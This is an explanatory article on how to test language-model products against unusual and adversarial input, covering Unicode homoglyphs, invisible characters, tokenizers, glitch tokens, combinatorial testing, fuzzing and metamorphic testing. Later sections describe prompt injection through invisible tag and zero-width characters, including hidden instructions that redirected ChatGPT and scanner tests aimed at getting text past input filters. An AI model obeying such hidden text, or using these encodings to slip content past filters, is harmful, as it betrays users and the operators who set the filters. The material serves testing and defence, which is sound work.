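# Testing Coverage and Adversarial Input Robustness in Language Model Interfaces

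## What happens to an input before the model answers?

Testing coverage and adversarial robustness are two measures of how well software handles input that its makers did not plan for. Coverage is the share of a defined set of things (kinds of input, branches of the code, internal states) that a test suite has exercised. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which software keeps working correctly when somebody chooses the input to make it fail. Software engineers have dealt with both for decades, but large language models make both harder. The chatbots, writing assistants and coding agents that use these models can return a different answer each time they receive the same text. They also accept free text in almost any script, length and layout, so they can't filter input with a simple rule the way a date field can reject everything that is not a date.

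A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It is one of several programs that handle a message. A typical product receives bytes, reads them as Unicode text, filters the text, inserts it into a template, splits the result into tokens, feeds the tokens to the model, draws an answer from the model's output, filters the answer and displays it. The details vary between products, and some have no filter. Each step works on its own version of the message, and many problems with unusual input start where two of those versions differ.

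A customer might ask a shop's AI assistant, "Is the lamp in stock?" If the "a" in "lamp" were a Cyrillic letter of the same shape, followed by an invisible zero-width space, the question would look the same to the customer.

| | Plain word | Altered word |
|---|---|---|
| What a person sees | lamp | lamp |
| Code points | U+006C, U+0061, U+006D, U+0070 | U+006C, U+0430, U+200B, U+006D, U+0070 |
| Bytes in UTF-8 | 6C 61 6D 70 | 6C D0 B0 E2 80 8B 6D 70 |
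| Most tokens it can become | 4 | 8 |

### Bytes, code points and the screen

A code point is the number that Unicode, the international standard for text, assigns to a character or control mark. People write it in hexadecimal after "U+". The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, sets the range at 1,114,112 code points. The newest version, Unicode 18.0 of September 2026, has 172,808 characters, according to Linuxiac's *Unicode 18.0 Released with 13,007 New Characters*. Latin "a" (U+0061) and Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) are homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different code points. Other characters, such as the zero width space (U+200B), are invisible. These mostly have legitimate uses, since the Unicode Consortium provides invisible layout controls to guide line breaking, word breaking and text direction.

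Computers store and send bytes, so a program needs an encoding, a rule for turning code points into bytes and back. The usual one is UTF-8, which uses one byte for each of the 128 characters of ASCII (an old set of unaccented Latin letters, digits, the space, common punctuation and control codes) and two to four bytes for every other character. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which 98.5% of websites use it. A program that guesses a different encoding gets different text from the same bytes. *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, an October 2024 post on the blog Language Log, included a file with two square brackets and twelve invisible characters between them. Chrome on one reader's Mac showed only a pair of brackets. Firefox on the same Mac and several readers' Windows computers showed accented letters and other stray characters, because the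 software had guessed an older Western European encoding.

Under that wrong guess, the altered word would appear as "lÐ°â€‹mp", which has eight visible characters. The plain word would be unchanged, because both encodings use the same bytes for unaccented Latin letters. A test suite in plain English would therefore pass despite this bug.

The difference is invisible on screen by design. In *Display of Unsupported Characters*, the Unicode Consortium asks that software draw nothing, at zero width, for a group of code points it does not otherwise support. These include the zero width space, the soft hyphen and the variation selectors (marks that pick one of several shapes for the character before them). Linuxiac reports that Unicode 18.0 suggests showing invalid sequences of variation selectors instead of hiding them. The reported change concerns only variation selectors, so the lamp question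 would still look ordinary. A tester reading a transcript on screen cannot tell the two versions apart without a tool that lists code points.

### The filter and the template

An input filter decides whether a message reaches the model. It may be a list of forbidden words or a classifier, a smaller model trained to sort messages into allowed and disallowed. A word list compares code points, so if the shop had a rule that sends every message with the word "lamp" to the lighting department, the altered question would not trigger it, though the model might well still interpret it correctly. A classifier has its own tokenizer, which may split text differently from the main model's. The filter and the model can therefore reach different results on the same message even if neither has a bug in the usual sense.

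Many filters first clean the text, for instance by normalization, which rewrites variants that Unicode treats as equivalent into one form. Cleaning creates a weakness if the filter checks the cleaned copy but the product passes the original to the model, because the model then never receives the version that the filter approved. Deleting odd parts of the text can also be unsafe. Firestone and colleagues quote a warning in the Unicode standard against silently ignoring invalid byte sequences, since the text on either side of the deleted bytes then joins up and can take on a new meaning, which the standard describes as dangerous in text with embedded program code.

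Next, the chat template places the customer's words among the operator's instructions and earlier turns, with markers that show where each part begins. *Back to Bytes* (Moryossef, Meister and colleagues, 2025) says a tokenizer has to represent conversation structure, tool calls and "thinking" spans alongside the text, and proposes encoding these as old control bytes that almost nobody types. A product using that scheme would have to keep those bytes out of customers' messages, or a customer's text could be mistaken for structure. Because the template adds this other text, a filter on the newest message checks only 22 code points (21 in the plain version), while the model processes a sequence that may run to thousands.

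### Why a model can accept any text

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are often pieces of words. The tokenizer can use only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary built from whole characters would need thousands of entries to begin with and would still lack some rare characters, which the tokenizer would have to reject, drop or replace.

A vocabulary that starts with one token for each of the 256 possible byte values can represent any text, in the worst case one byte at a time. Longer pieces that are common in ordinary text are then added. Firestone and colleagues sort tokenizers into two designs. Byte-level tokenizers, which they find in OpenAI's models since GPT-2, in Qwen and in Llama 3, may put any run of bytes into a token, including half a character. Byte-fallback tokenizers, as in Mistral's models and Gemma 1 to 3, keep whole characters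 together and use single bytes for characters the vocabulary lacks. Their example is a many-eyed letter "o" found in a single 15th-century manuscript. Gemma 3's tokenizer has no token for it and writes it as three single bytes.

This coverage is narrow because the model can take in the letter, but those bytes may have appeared so rarely in training that it has learned little about them. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found that single-byte tokens are a common source of under-trained tokens, vocabulary entries that appear rarely or never in a model's training. Rare text also takes more compute to process because, as *Bit-level BPE* (2025) points out, spelling it in bytes makes the sequence longer.

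In the lamp question, the plain word may well be a single token. The altered word cannot be that token, because its bytes are different. Firestone and colleagues point out that, in general, every tokenizer must represent look-alike strings with different tokens. How the altered word splits depends on the vocabulary, but a likely result is "l", then the Cyrillic letter as one or two tokens, the zero width space as one to three, and "mp" as one or two.

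How a tokenizer splits a string is partly arbitrary, even for ordinary text. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) shows this with the string "aaaa" and GPT-2's tokenizer. The vocabulary has a token for each run of one to four a's, so there are eight ways to split the string (1+3, 2+2 and so on). The tokenizer always returns the single token for all four, so the model has seen little of the other seven splits.

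Splitting text into tokens in an unusual way need not reduce a model's accuracy much. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) split school mathematics problems into one character per token, and Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.4%. However, the text in that test contained no foreign letters or invisible marks.

### One answer out of many

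For a given sequence of tokens the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The product usually draws one of them at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until a stop marker comes up. With $x$ for everything that the model received and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the answer, the chance of that exact answer is

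$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each test samples one answer from a distribution of possible answers. Suppose the altered lamp question leads to a wrong answer in 5% of samples, which is the failure's elicitation probability for this input. One test passes with probability 0.95, and five tests all pass with probability $0.95^5$, about 0.77. A tester who runs five tests would probably see no failures and close the ticket, even though about one in twenty customers who send the message would get a wrong answer. Setting the product to always choose the most likely token removes this randomness, but customers may be using a different setting from the one tested.

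The model's answer is then converted in reverse, from tokens to bytes to text. Byte tokens also cause problems here, because a model can produce bytes that form no valid character. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary containing a token that is not valid UTF-8 on its own can generate invalid output, and both designs have such tokens. Training makes invalid output rarer, but in the training runs behind *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), the model's text prediction levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens, while its ability to produce valid UTF-8 took 4.2 billion.

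Streaming can also cause disagreement about what the text is. Most chat products show an answer piece by piece while the model is still producing it. Firestone and colleagues take the opening words of the *Rigveda*, which one OpenAI tokenizer cuts into twelve tokens, with some characters split between two tokens. Decoding all twelve at once gives the right text, but decoding the first five and the other seven separately and then joining the results gives a damaged one. In 2023, a user reported this fault in Hugging Face's model-serving software, and three other serving systems (vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang) had it for the same reason. An output filter that reads the stream can therefore receive text that differs from the logged text. It may also pass the first half of an answer before the model has produced the second half.

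### Kinds of unusual input, kinds of failure

Most unusual input is probably accidental. People copy text out of web pages and scanned documents, write in rare scripts, and send files in the wrong encoding. The lamp question could easily be an accident too. A customer who also writes Serbian may have left the keyboard on Cyrillic for one letter, and the zero width space may have come with a pasted product name. Copied text may come to contain more invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium noted in 2026 that outside specifications propose to hide metadata in plain text using variation selectors, and anyone who copied such text would copy the selectors with it.

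Other input is unusual because the sender prefers it that way, such as words in superscript or full-width letters, rows of emoji, and pictures made of punctuation. Some input is adversarial, meaning the sender chose it to make the system fail. Language Log describes a demonstration from January 2024 in which invisible instructions inside pasted text made ChatGPT call an image generator that was not mentioned in the visible text.

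Accidents, play and attacks differ in the sender's purpose, but the eight bytes of the altered "lamp" are the same in all three cases. Deliberate changes are not always more harmful than accidental ones. When Zhuo and colleagues put typing errors into 30% of the eligible words of their mathematics problems, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 48.2%. Each affected word got four errors, far more than most customers would make. With an invisible character after every visible one, which they class as obfuscation, accuracy was 43.4%. Purpose matters because it affects how predictable the inputs are. A company can measure from its logs how often accidents happen, and next month will probably be similar, but an attacker looks for whatever fails and sends it again.

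The product can also fail in different ways. It can crash or return garbled text, give a readable but wrong answer, or breach its operator's policy, as when the shop's assistant gives out another customer's address. Fixing one kind of failure can expose another. SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a grammar, worked on characters when it should have worked on bytes. When Firestone and colleagues had it answer 100 tweets with one emoji each, the old version crashed on every tweet. The repaired version never crashed. It chose the correct emoji for 62 tweets and answered the other 38 incorrectly. Such errors couldn't be counted while the tool was crashing.

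To count failures, testers need a test oracle, the rule or judge that decides whether an output is correct. The oracle for a crash is trivial. Identifying a wrong answer requires knowing the right one, which is why researchers favor mathematics problems. To identify a policy breach, a person or another model that serves as the oracle applies a written policy to free text, and two such judges can disagree about the same answer.

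Testers can't try every input, so they also group inputs into classes whose members they treat as alike, and let one member stand for the rest. Class coverage is the share of these classes that the suite has tried at least once. This measure is reliable only if the members of a class really are alike, and with language models they may differ greatly. For example, a tester might treat all text with invisible characters between the letters as one class. When Zhuo and colleagues used a single variation selector throughout, Qwen3-30B reached 67.1% on the mathematics problems, but when they drew at random from all 256 selectors, it reached 2.2%. A suite that had tried only the repeated selector would count the class as covered and miss this drop.

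Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. The people or programs doing it follow whatever looks promising and don't need a list of input classes. Because they choose inputs that do damage, their success rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary customers will encounter a failure.

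## How many inputs can conventional quality assurance enumerate?

Testers can try every very short input, so they don't need to group these inputs into classes or use red teams. Unicode has 1,114,112 code points, but 2,048 of them are surrogates, which UTF-16 uses in pairs and which have no valid form in UTF-8. That leaves 1,112,064 that can appear in a well-formed message. At 1,000 tests per second, sending each of them once takes less than 19 minutes.

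Fewer than one in six code points have a character so far, but the others can also appear in input. The Unicode Consortium says programs should preserve unassigned code points, because the sender may be using a newer version of the standard. Even the 66 "noncharacters" that it reserves for internal use have valid byte encodings. A test suite that covered every assigned character in August 2026 would have missed the 13,007 that Unicode 18.0 added in September, and the training data for a model trained before then probably contained very few of them.

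Enumerating every possible input becomes impractical soon after inputs exceed one token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for the two models. Rounded to 200,000, this vocabulary allows $200{,}000^n$ sequences of $n$ tokens.

| Length in tokens | Sequences | Time at 1,000 tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
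| 2 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 years |
| 3 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | about 250,000 years |
| 10 | about 10⁵³ | about 3 × 10⁴² years |

A tokenizer never produces some of these sequences, because it normally merges two neighboring tokens into a longer one if its vocabulary has it. But even if only one ten-token sequence in a million could occur, 10⁴⁷ would remain, which is far too many to test, and ten tokens is a short question. The table also assumes only one run per input, which is too few when the product draws its answers at random.

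### Classes and boundaries

Testers of ordinary software face the same problem on a smaller scale, and they also rely on input classes. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) consider it reasonable in many cases to assume that software handles all the inputs in a class alike, if the classes are well chosen.

In ordinary code, a tester can often check the assumption by reading the program. If a date field rejects any month above 12 with a single check, then 13 and 14 take the same path, and testing one gives good evidence about the other. Boundary-value testing adds inputs on either side of each limit (here 12 and 13), where mistakes are common. Single values outside the expected range have caused some famous failures. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose horizontal velocity exceeded Ariane 4's and made a number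 conversion fail, and the warship USS Yorktown, where a zero in one database field led to a division by zero that crashed the ship's network.

The code around a language model has many such limits, including the maximum message length and the points where UTF-8 goes from one byte per character to two (between U+007F and U+0080), from two to three (between U+07FF and U+0800) and from three to four (between U+FFFF and U+10000). Boundary tests still work there. The model itself has no equivalent of the line about months. It does much the same arithmetic on every input, and the differences in its behavior come from billions of learned numbers, so a tester can't find the edges of a class by reading the code.

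Those edges can be in surprising places. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked a model about an icon library with a two-word name. The model described the library when there was a space between the words, but described a game about building forts when there wasn't. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, removed one space from a question about a game studio, and an older OpenAI model wrote about curry. A tester could reasonably have put both spellings of each name in one class and tested only one of them.

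*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) recounts a general argument of this kind that the computer scientist John Rushby made in 1992. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behavior is continuous, so similar loads have similar effects. Software is discontinuous, so a test gives information only about the cases it ran. Input classes have still worked tolerably well for ordinary software, probably because testers could see most of the discontinuities in the specification or the code. With a language model, testers have to look for them by experiment, testing several members of each class and checking whether the results agree. The variation selectors described in the previous section would have failed this check immediately.

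### Combinations of factors

Combinatorial testing assumes instead that a failure usually needs only a few conditions to coincide. The shop's testers might describe each message by ten factors, such as script, length, layout, invisible characters and place in the conversation. With five values for each factor, there are $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 combinations. Suppose the assistant fails whenever a zero-width space appears inside a table. Only two factors matter, so the testers need only a suite in which every pair of values from two different factors appears at least once, not every combination of all ten.

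Ten factors form $\binom{10}{2} = 45$ pairs. With five values per factor, each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125 to cover. Each message sets a value for every factor, so it covers 45 of these combinations, and the suite needs at least 1,125 / 45 = 25 tests. In general, if each factor has $v$ values, covering every combination of values for every set of $t$ factors takes at least $v^t$ tests.

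| Factors that must coincide | Combinations of values to cover | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 25 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 625 |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Ten factors with five values each need more than 25 tests to cover every pair of values. A suite of 25 would have to include each pair exactly once, so any two tests could agree on at most one factor. Each value would appear in five tests, so a given message would share its script with four other messages, its length with a different four, and so on. Ten factors would require 40 other messages, but the suite has only 24, enough for at most six factors. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that real suites may need up to two or three times the theoretical minimum, which would be 50 to 75 tests here.

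The evidence that a few conditions are enough to trigger a failure comes from fault records. Kuhn and colleagues analyzed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software. One of those studies covered 342 recalls of medical devices, of which 109 had enough detail to count the conditions. Testing all pairs of conditions would have found 97% of the 109 faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. The failures of the NASA system, which was still in development, were harder to trigger than those of the finished medical devices, although developers would usually have removed the easy bugs from a finished product.

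According to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), pairwise testing can find 50 to 97% of faults, depending on the study. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term "interaction rule" for the pattern that most faults involve only a few factors, and recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors. According to NIST, several studies found that such test suites caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught.

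Records of faults are biased because people can only count the conditions of failures they have noticed and understood. A fault that needs nine conditions to trigger it may never be reported, or its report may be one of the 233 recalls that lacked detail. The comparisons with exhaustive testing avoid this bias, but they are only possible for small programs.

All of this evidence concerns ordinary software, so it doesn't show whether the interaction rule holds for language models. The most similar system in the data is an expert system that autonomously planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Pairwise tests found over 80% of two kinds of flaw in its planning but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interface. Kuhn and colleagues also limit their claim to programs whose factors have few values and whose behavior doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. A conversation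 is a sequence of events, and each position in it can hold any of 200,000 tokens. If each position were treated as a factor, covering all pairs of values in a ten-token message would take at least 200,000² = 4 × 10¹⁰ tests. Combinatorial testing is therefore useful only after testers group each factor's values into a few classes, and any mistake in those classes carries over into the test suite.

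Because a model's answers vary randomly, each test has to be run many times, but the total is manageable. Suppose the zero width space in the table causes a wrong answer in 5% of samples. In a suite of 50 tests, a given pair of values comes up twice on average, so running the suite once would miss this failure about nine times in ten. Running each test 59 times gives at least a 95% chance of catching it, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. The whole suite would then produce 2,950 answers, which most companies could collect but not read by hand.

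### Fuzzing and regression suites

Fuzzing does not need a list of combinations. A program generates thousands of inputs, at random or by altering real ones, and checks for failures. It can find inputs that no tester would have thought of, but a run that finds no failures is hard to interpret. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer was part of the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so the security researcher in charge decided from experience when to stop. Böhme wants to replace that judgment with statistical estimates of what a run has missed.

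Fuzzers also work poorly when only a tiny part of the input space triggers the behavior of interest. Some file formats require a fixed number at the start, and a random file almost never passes this check. Language is a more extreme case. Tokens drawn at random almost never form a question, so a purely random fuzzer would mainly test how the shop's assistant responds to gibberish. The shop would get much more relevant tests by altering real messages, but those tests would stay close to messages it already has.

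A flaky test passes on one run and fails on the next, and nearly all tests of language models are flaky. Böhme distinguishes two causes. One is randomness in the program, which statistical methods can handle if the runs are independent. The other is state left over from earlier tests, which he advises avoiding by starting every test from exactly the same state. For a chatbot, that means starting a new conversation and clearing any memory feature, because otherwise an earlier fuzzed message might cause a later one to fail.

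A regression suite is a fixed list of inputs that testers rerun after each change to check that what used to work still does. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes regression suites for products like clinical research platforms, including "golden" sets of queries for checking factual accuracy. Such suites are useful partly because an assistant can change while the product's own code stays the same, for example when the model's provider releases a new version or somebody edits the documents the assistant searches. A regression suite can detect such changes on the inputs in its list, but it finds new weaknesses only by luck, because somebody has already thought of those inputs.

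### Testing every token

Single tokens are the case where enumeration has worked. The aim is to find under-trained tokens, which exist because developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A username that appears thousands of times in the first collection may be missing from the second, so it gets a token that the model learns almost nothing about. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building a vocabulary, also leaves fragments behind, because it merges short tokens into longer ones and keeps the short ones even if they almost never occur alone.

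*Fishing for Magikarp* looks for suspects in the model's weights before it sends any prompts. A model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token that it can produce, its output embedding. Training adjusts all of these vectors at every step. For tokens that are never the correct next token, the adjustments push in a similar direction each time, so untrained tokens end up with similar vectors. The method takes a set $t_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders, and averages their output vectors $E_i$:

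$$u_{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{1}{|t_{\mathrm{ref}}|} \sum_{i \in t_{\mathrm{ref}}} E_i .$$

It then computes the cosine distance of every token from this average:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\lVert E_i \rVert \, \lVert u_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert} .$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles, so a small value is suspicious. Many models have a second set of vectors, the input embeddings, for the tokens they read. For these models, the method uses the length of the input vector instead. The training text changes a token's input vector only when the token appears in it. The vector of an absent token therefore stays near its small starting value, or drifts toward zero if the training procedure shrinks all weights slightly at each step, as many do.

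The second stage is ordinary testing. The method puts the most suspicious 2% of tokens into repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. It counts a token as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%.

A test on the open model OLMo compared the shortcut with full enumeration. Prompting with all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, while prompting with only the 993 most suspicious confirmed 175. The shortcut found 92% of the under-trained tokens with 2% of the prompts. Of the 48,582 tokens it skipped, 16 were under-trained, or about one in 3,000. Testers can rarely measure how much they missed, and this figure is available only because someone also tested every eligible token.

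Across the models in the study, the confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. Which tokens fail depends on the model as well as the tokenizer, so a list of bad tokens for one model is only a rough guide to those in another. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J share a tokenizer, but 67 tokens failed in the first and 200 in the second, probably because GPT-J's training text differed more from the text used to build the tokenizer.

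Li and colleagues built a detector, GlitchHunter, on the related observation that glitch tokens lie close together in the embedding space. It links tokens with similar vectors into a graph and repeatedly searches the clusters for tokens that fail. On eight open models, its precision (the share of flagged tokens that were glitch tokens) reached 99.44%. Its recall (the share of all glitch tokens that it flagged) averaged 63.20%, and it used 73.40% fewer queries than an exhaustive search. For a team that can run the model freely, missing more than a third of the glitch tokens to save queries looks like a poor trade, since a vocabulary is small enough to test completely.

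Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 tokens. They asked each model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, which took about 5.5 million prompts. Each model failed at least one task for between 11.86% and 19.50% of the tokens in its vocabulary. They also cite GlitchMiner, another detector published in 2026, which uses gradient-based optimization to search for such tokens.

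This is far more than *Fishing for Magikarp* reported. Its method confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, while 22,026 failed in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the gap may exist because the earlier method tested only 2% of the vocabulary, but the different definition of failure probably explains most of it. The newer tests include counting letters, which a model can get wrong even in a familiar word. However, only 15 to 29% of the failing tokens failed the counting task alone. Many of the failures also matter in practice. When Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 failing tokens in each of five models, the models made a mistake on 70.7% of them in at least one of three more realistic tasks: answering a question about the thing named, copying a string exactly and completing an identifier in program code.

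GlitchPatch then repairs these tokens without changing the model. Most tokens can also be spelled with other, usually shorter tokens, so the program looks for a spelling that uses only tokens that passed all three tasks, tests it and stores it in a table. On average, this fixed 85.10% of the failing tokens. The table works for only one version of a model, and rebuilding it takes 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors.

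The full sweep is worth running again after a fix, because a fix can break tokens that used to work. Tang and colleagues first tried a simpler repair, deleting the tokenizer's rules for building the failing tokens so that the text would reach the model in smaller pieces. In Llama 3.1 8B, this repaired 36.82% of the failing tokens. However, the tokenizer builds some long, working tokens out of failing shorter ones, and 9.73% of the tokens that had worked before now failed. A regression suite containing only the known bad tokens would have shown an improvement, even though the share of failing tokens in the whole vocabulary rose from 17.17% to 18.91%.

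### From one token to two

More computing time alone isn't enough to extend this success to pairs of tokens, because Llama 3.1's 128,256 tokens form about 16 billion ordered pairs. Testers can't use the shortcut through the weights either, because the model stores a vector for each token but not for each pair.

Tokens that work separately may not work together. GlitchPatch offers some evidence of this, since its replacement sequences consist only of tokens that passed all three tasks on their own, yet some of the sequences fail. In Qwen3.8-27B, the program repaired 71.83% of the failing tokens when it tested only the candidate that its quick scoring method ranked first, and 87.50% when it tested the top eight. So for at least 15% of the failing tokens, the first sequence didn't work and another one did.

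The quick scoring method uses measured failure rates for neighboring tokens. Without them, the repair rate fell from 87.50% to 81.73%. Tang and colleagues measure these rates only for pairs that occur in a candidate sequence. This is sensible because a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens has about 6 × 10¹⁰ pairs, but it leaves the great majority of them untested.

A sweep tests each token in only a few prompts, so a token that the model can repeat on request might still cause a mistake in the middle of a customer's order. Conversely, 29.3% of the sampled failing tokens caused no mistake in any of the three realistic tasks.

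### Judging answers without knowing them

Another advantage of the token sweep is that a program can work out the right answer from the prompt. If the task is to repeat a string, the right answer is that string. Few real questions have answers that are so easy to determine, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem. Zhou points out that traditional testing assumes the program behaves the same way each time and has a clear rule for what it should do, and that machine learning violates both assumptions.

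The oracle also limits what fuzzing can find. Böhme notes that a fuzzer can attack a program successfully without detecting its success if it has no check for that kind of attack. Any statistical guarantee from the campaign therefore applies only to failures the fuzzer can detect. For example, a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss an assistant's wrong answers written in good English.

One partial solution is differential testing, in which two systems receive the same input and the tester examines the cases where they disagree. Metamorphic testing needs only one system. The tester changes the input in a way that should not matter and checks whether the answer stays the same. If $f$ is the assistant and $T$ is the change, the test is

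$$f(T(x)) \approx f(x).$$

For the shop, $x$ could be the plain lamp question and $T$ the insertion of a zero-width space. If the assistant says yes to one version and no to the other, the tester knows that at least one answer is wrong without knowing how many lamps there are. The shop could apply the same test to thousands of old messages from its logs, even though nobody has written down the correct answers.

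The method detects only inconsistency, so an assistant that says yes to both versions passes even if the last lamp was sold in May. The tester must also choose changes that don't affect the correct answer. A zero width space is irrelevant to a question about stock, but it can change the correct answer if a customer asks how many characters a product code has. The tester also has to define $\approx$ so that "Yes, we have three" and "It's in stock" count as the same answer. A person or a second model usually has to make that comparison. This brings back a version of the oracle problem, though comparing two answers is probably easier than knowing the correct one.

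A single comparison is unreliable because the assistant's answers vary randomly. If the assistant gets the plain question wrong 5% of the time and the invisible character has no effect, the answers to the two versions will still disagree with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. If the character raises the error rate to 20%, the probability of disagreement becomes 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 23%. A tester who sees one disagreement can't tell which case applies. Testers can instead run both versions many times and compare the disagreement rate between the versions with the rate between repeated runs of the plain question.

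### A fixed suite for encodings

Companies can get some of these tests ready-made from vulnerability scanners. For example, garak, an open-source scanner for language models, has a group of tests for unusual encodings. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, contains a March 2026 report on one of these tests, run on Essential AI's model rnj-1-instruct. The test uses invisible Unicode tag characters to try to get text past input filters. Two detectors each judged 256 attempts, and the model passed 254 according to one and 249 according to the other.

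The failure rate was 0.8% or 2.7%, depending on the detector used. Judging by their names, DecodeMatch looks for an exact decoding of the hidden text and DecodeApprox accepts an approximate one. If the detectors work correctly, the failures are solid evidence that the model can fail on this kind of input.

The passes are harder to interpret. A model may pass because it refuses to act on hidden text, or because it can't read tag characters at all. In the second case, a more capable successor might read them and do worse on the same test. The 256 attempts aren't a random sample of what customers or attackers send, so 99.2% isn't an estimate of how often the shop's assistant would cope with tag characters. They cover only one encoding, and a model that passes could still fail when tag characters appear together with homoglyphs or inside a table. The report concerns the model as one hosting company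 served it, and the shop's own filter and template could change the result in either direction. Because anyone can download the suite, a developer can fix a model's responses to these exact prompts without fixing its responses to close variants.

Most of these objections matter much less when the shop uses the scanner as a regression suite. If the model passes 254 attempts one month and 180 after an update, the way it handles tag characters has changed, and the testers know to look there first.

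## What do unusual characters, encodings and layouts do to models?

Unusual input can make a model get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly in plain text. It can also weaken the model's safety behavior, so that the model helps with a harmful request or obeys text hidden in a web page. Testers should count these failures separately, because a change to the input can cause one without the other. A change can even increase one while reducing the other, since a model must be able to read a disguised request to comply with it.

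### Invisible characters as noise

Zhuo and colleagues measured accuracy on school mathematics problems with one, two or three variation selectors, drawn at random from all 256, inserted after every visible character.

| Correct answers (%), by selectors per visible character | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
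| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These six models score within three points of each other on clean problems, but between 10.0% and 88.5% with one selector per character, a spread that a tester could not have predicted from the clean scores. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same family, but Qwen3-14B (11.7%) did worse than Qwen3-4B (15.1%). Llama 3.1 70B also did worse than Qwen3-4B. The drop from 67.1% to 2.2% mentioned earlier, when 256 different selectors replaced a single repeated one, was probably measured at the highest dose (three selectors per visible character), since Qwen3-30B still solved 43.4% of the problems at the lowest dose.

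The selectors force the tokenizer to put each letter in its own token, and they also add noise between the letters. Most of the loss must come from the noise, because splitting words has little effect by itself. Putting each character in its own token lowered Qwen3-30B's score on clean text by less than three points, and the model still solved 93.5% of the problems when Zhuo and colleagues cut each word at a random point instead.

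Models remove some of this noise by writing out a clean copy of the problem before solving it. At the lowest noise level, Qwen3-30B attempted this in 67.3% of its responses. It solved about half of those problems (49.6%) and a third of the others. An instruction to remove meaningless invisible characters raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. The same example raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8%. Writing a clean copy therefore probably helps, although the instruction also told the model that the text contained noise, which may have helped by itself.

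The copying can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-30B writes "the" in its clean copy as a single token, so it must have recovered the whole word before writing it. Zhuo and colleagues found attention heads (components that control which earlier tokens the model draws on) in Qwen3-14B that put most of their weight on the visible characters. They conclude that the model filters out the noise internally as it processes the text, without applying a fixed rule.

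The model filters out selectors less well in long texts than in short ones, whereas a fixed rule for deleting them would work equally well on both. When the problem followed an irrelevant story about an arcade game, with selectors throughout the text, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 37.0%, 28.9% and 5.2% as the story got longer. Without selectors, the longest story lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A shop that tested its assistant only on short questions with invisible characters would learn little about how it handles long ones.

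How hard a text is for people to read is also a poor predictor of how hard it is for a model. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 90.4% of the problems when every eligible word had its letters in random order, which makes the text almost unreadable for people. It solved 16.0% when every eligible word had four typing errors, which people find easier to read. Scrambling keeps all the letters of a word, so the model can still work out the word, whereas typing errors delete some letters and replace others.

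### Invisible characters as a message

Invisible characters can also spell out an instruction. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested whether models obey such instructions by pairing each of 30 visible trivia questions with a hidden instruction to give an answer other than the known one. Graves wrote the instruction either in binary, using zero-width characters, or in tag characters, an invisible set that mirrors ASCII.

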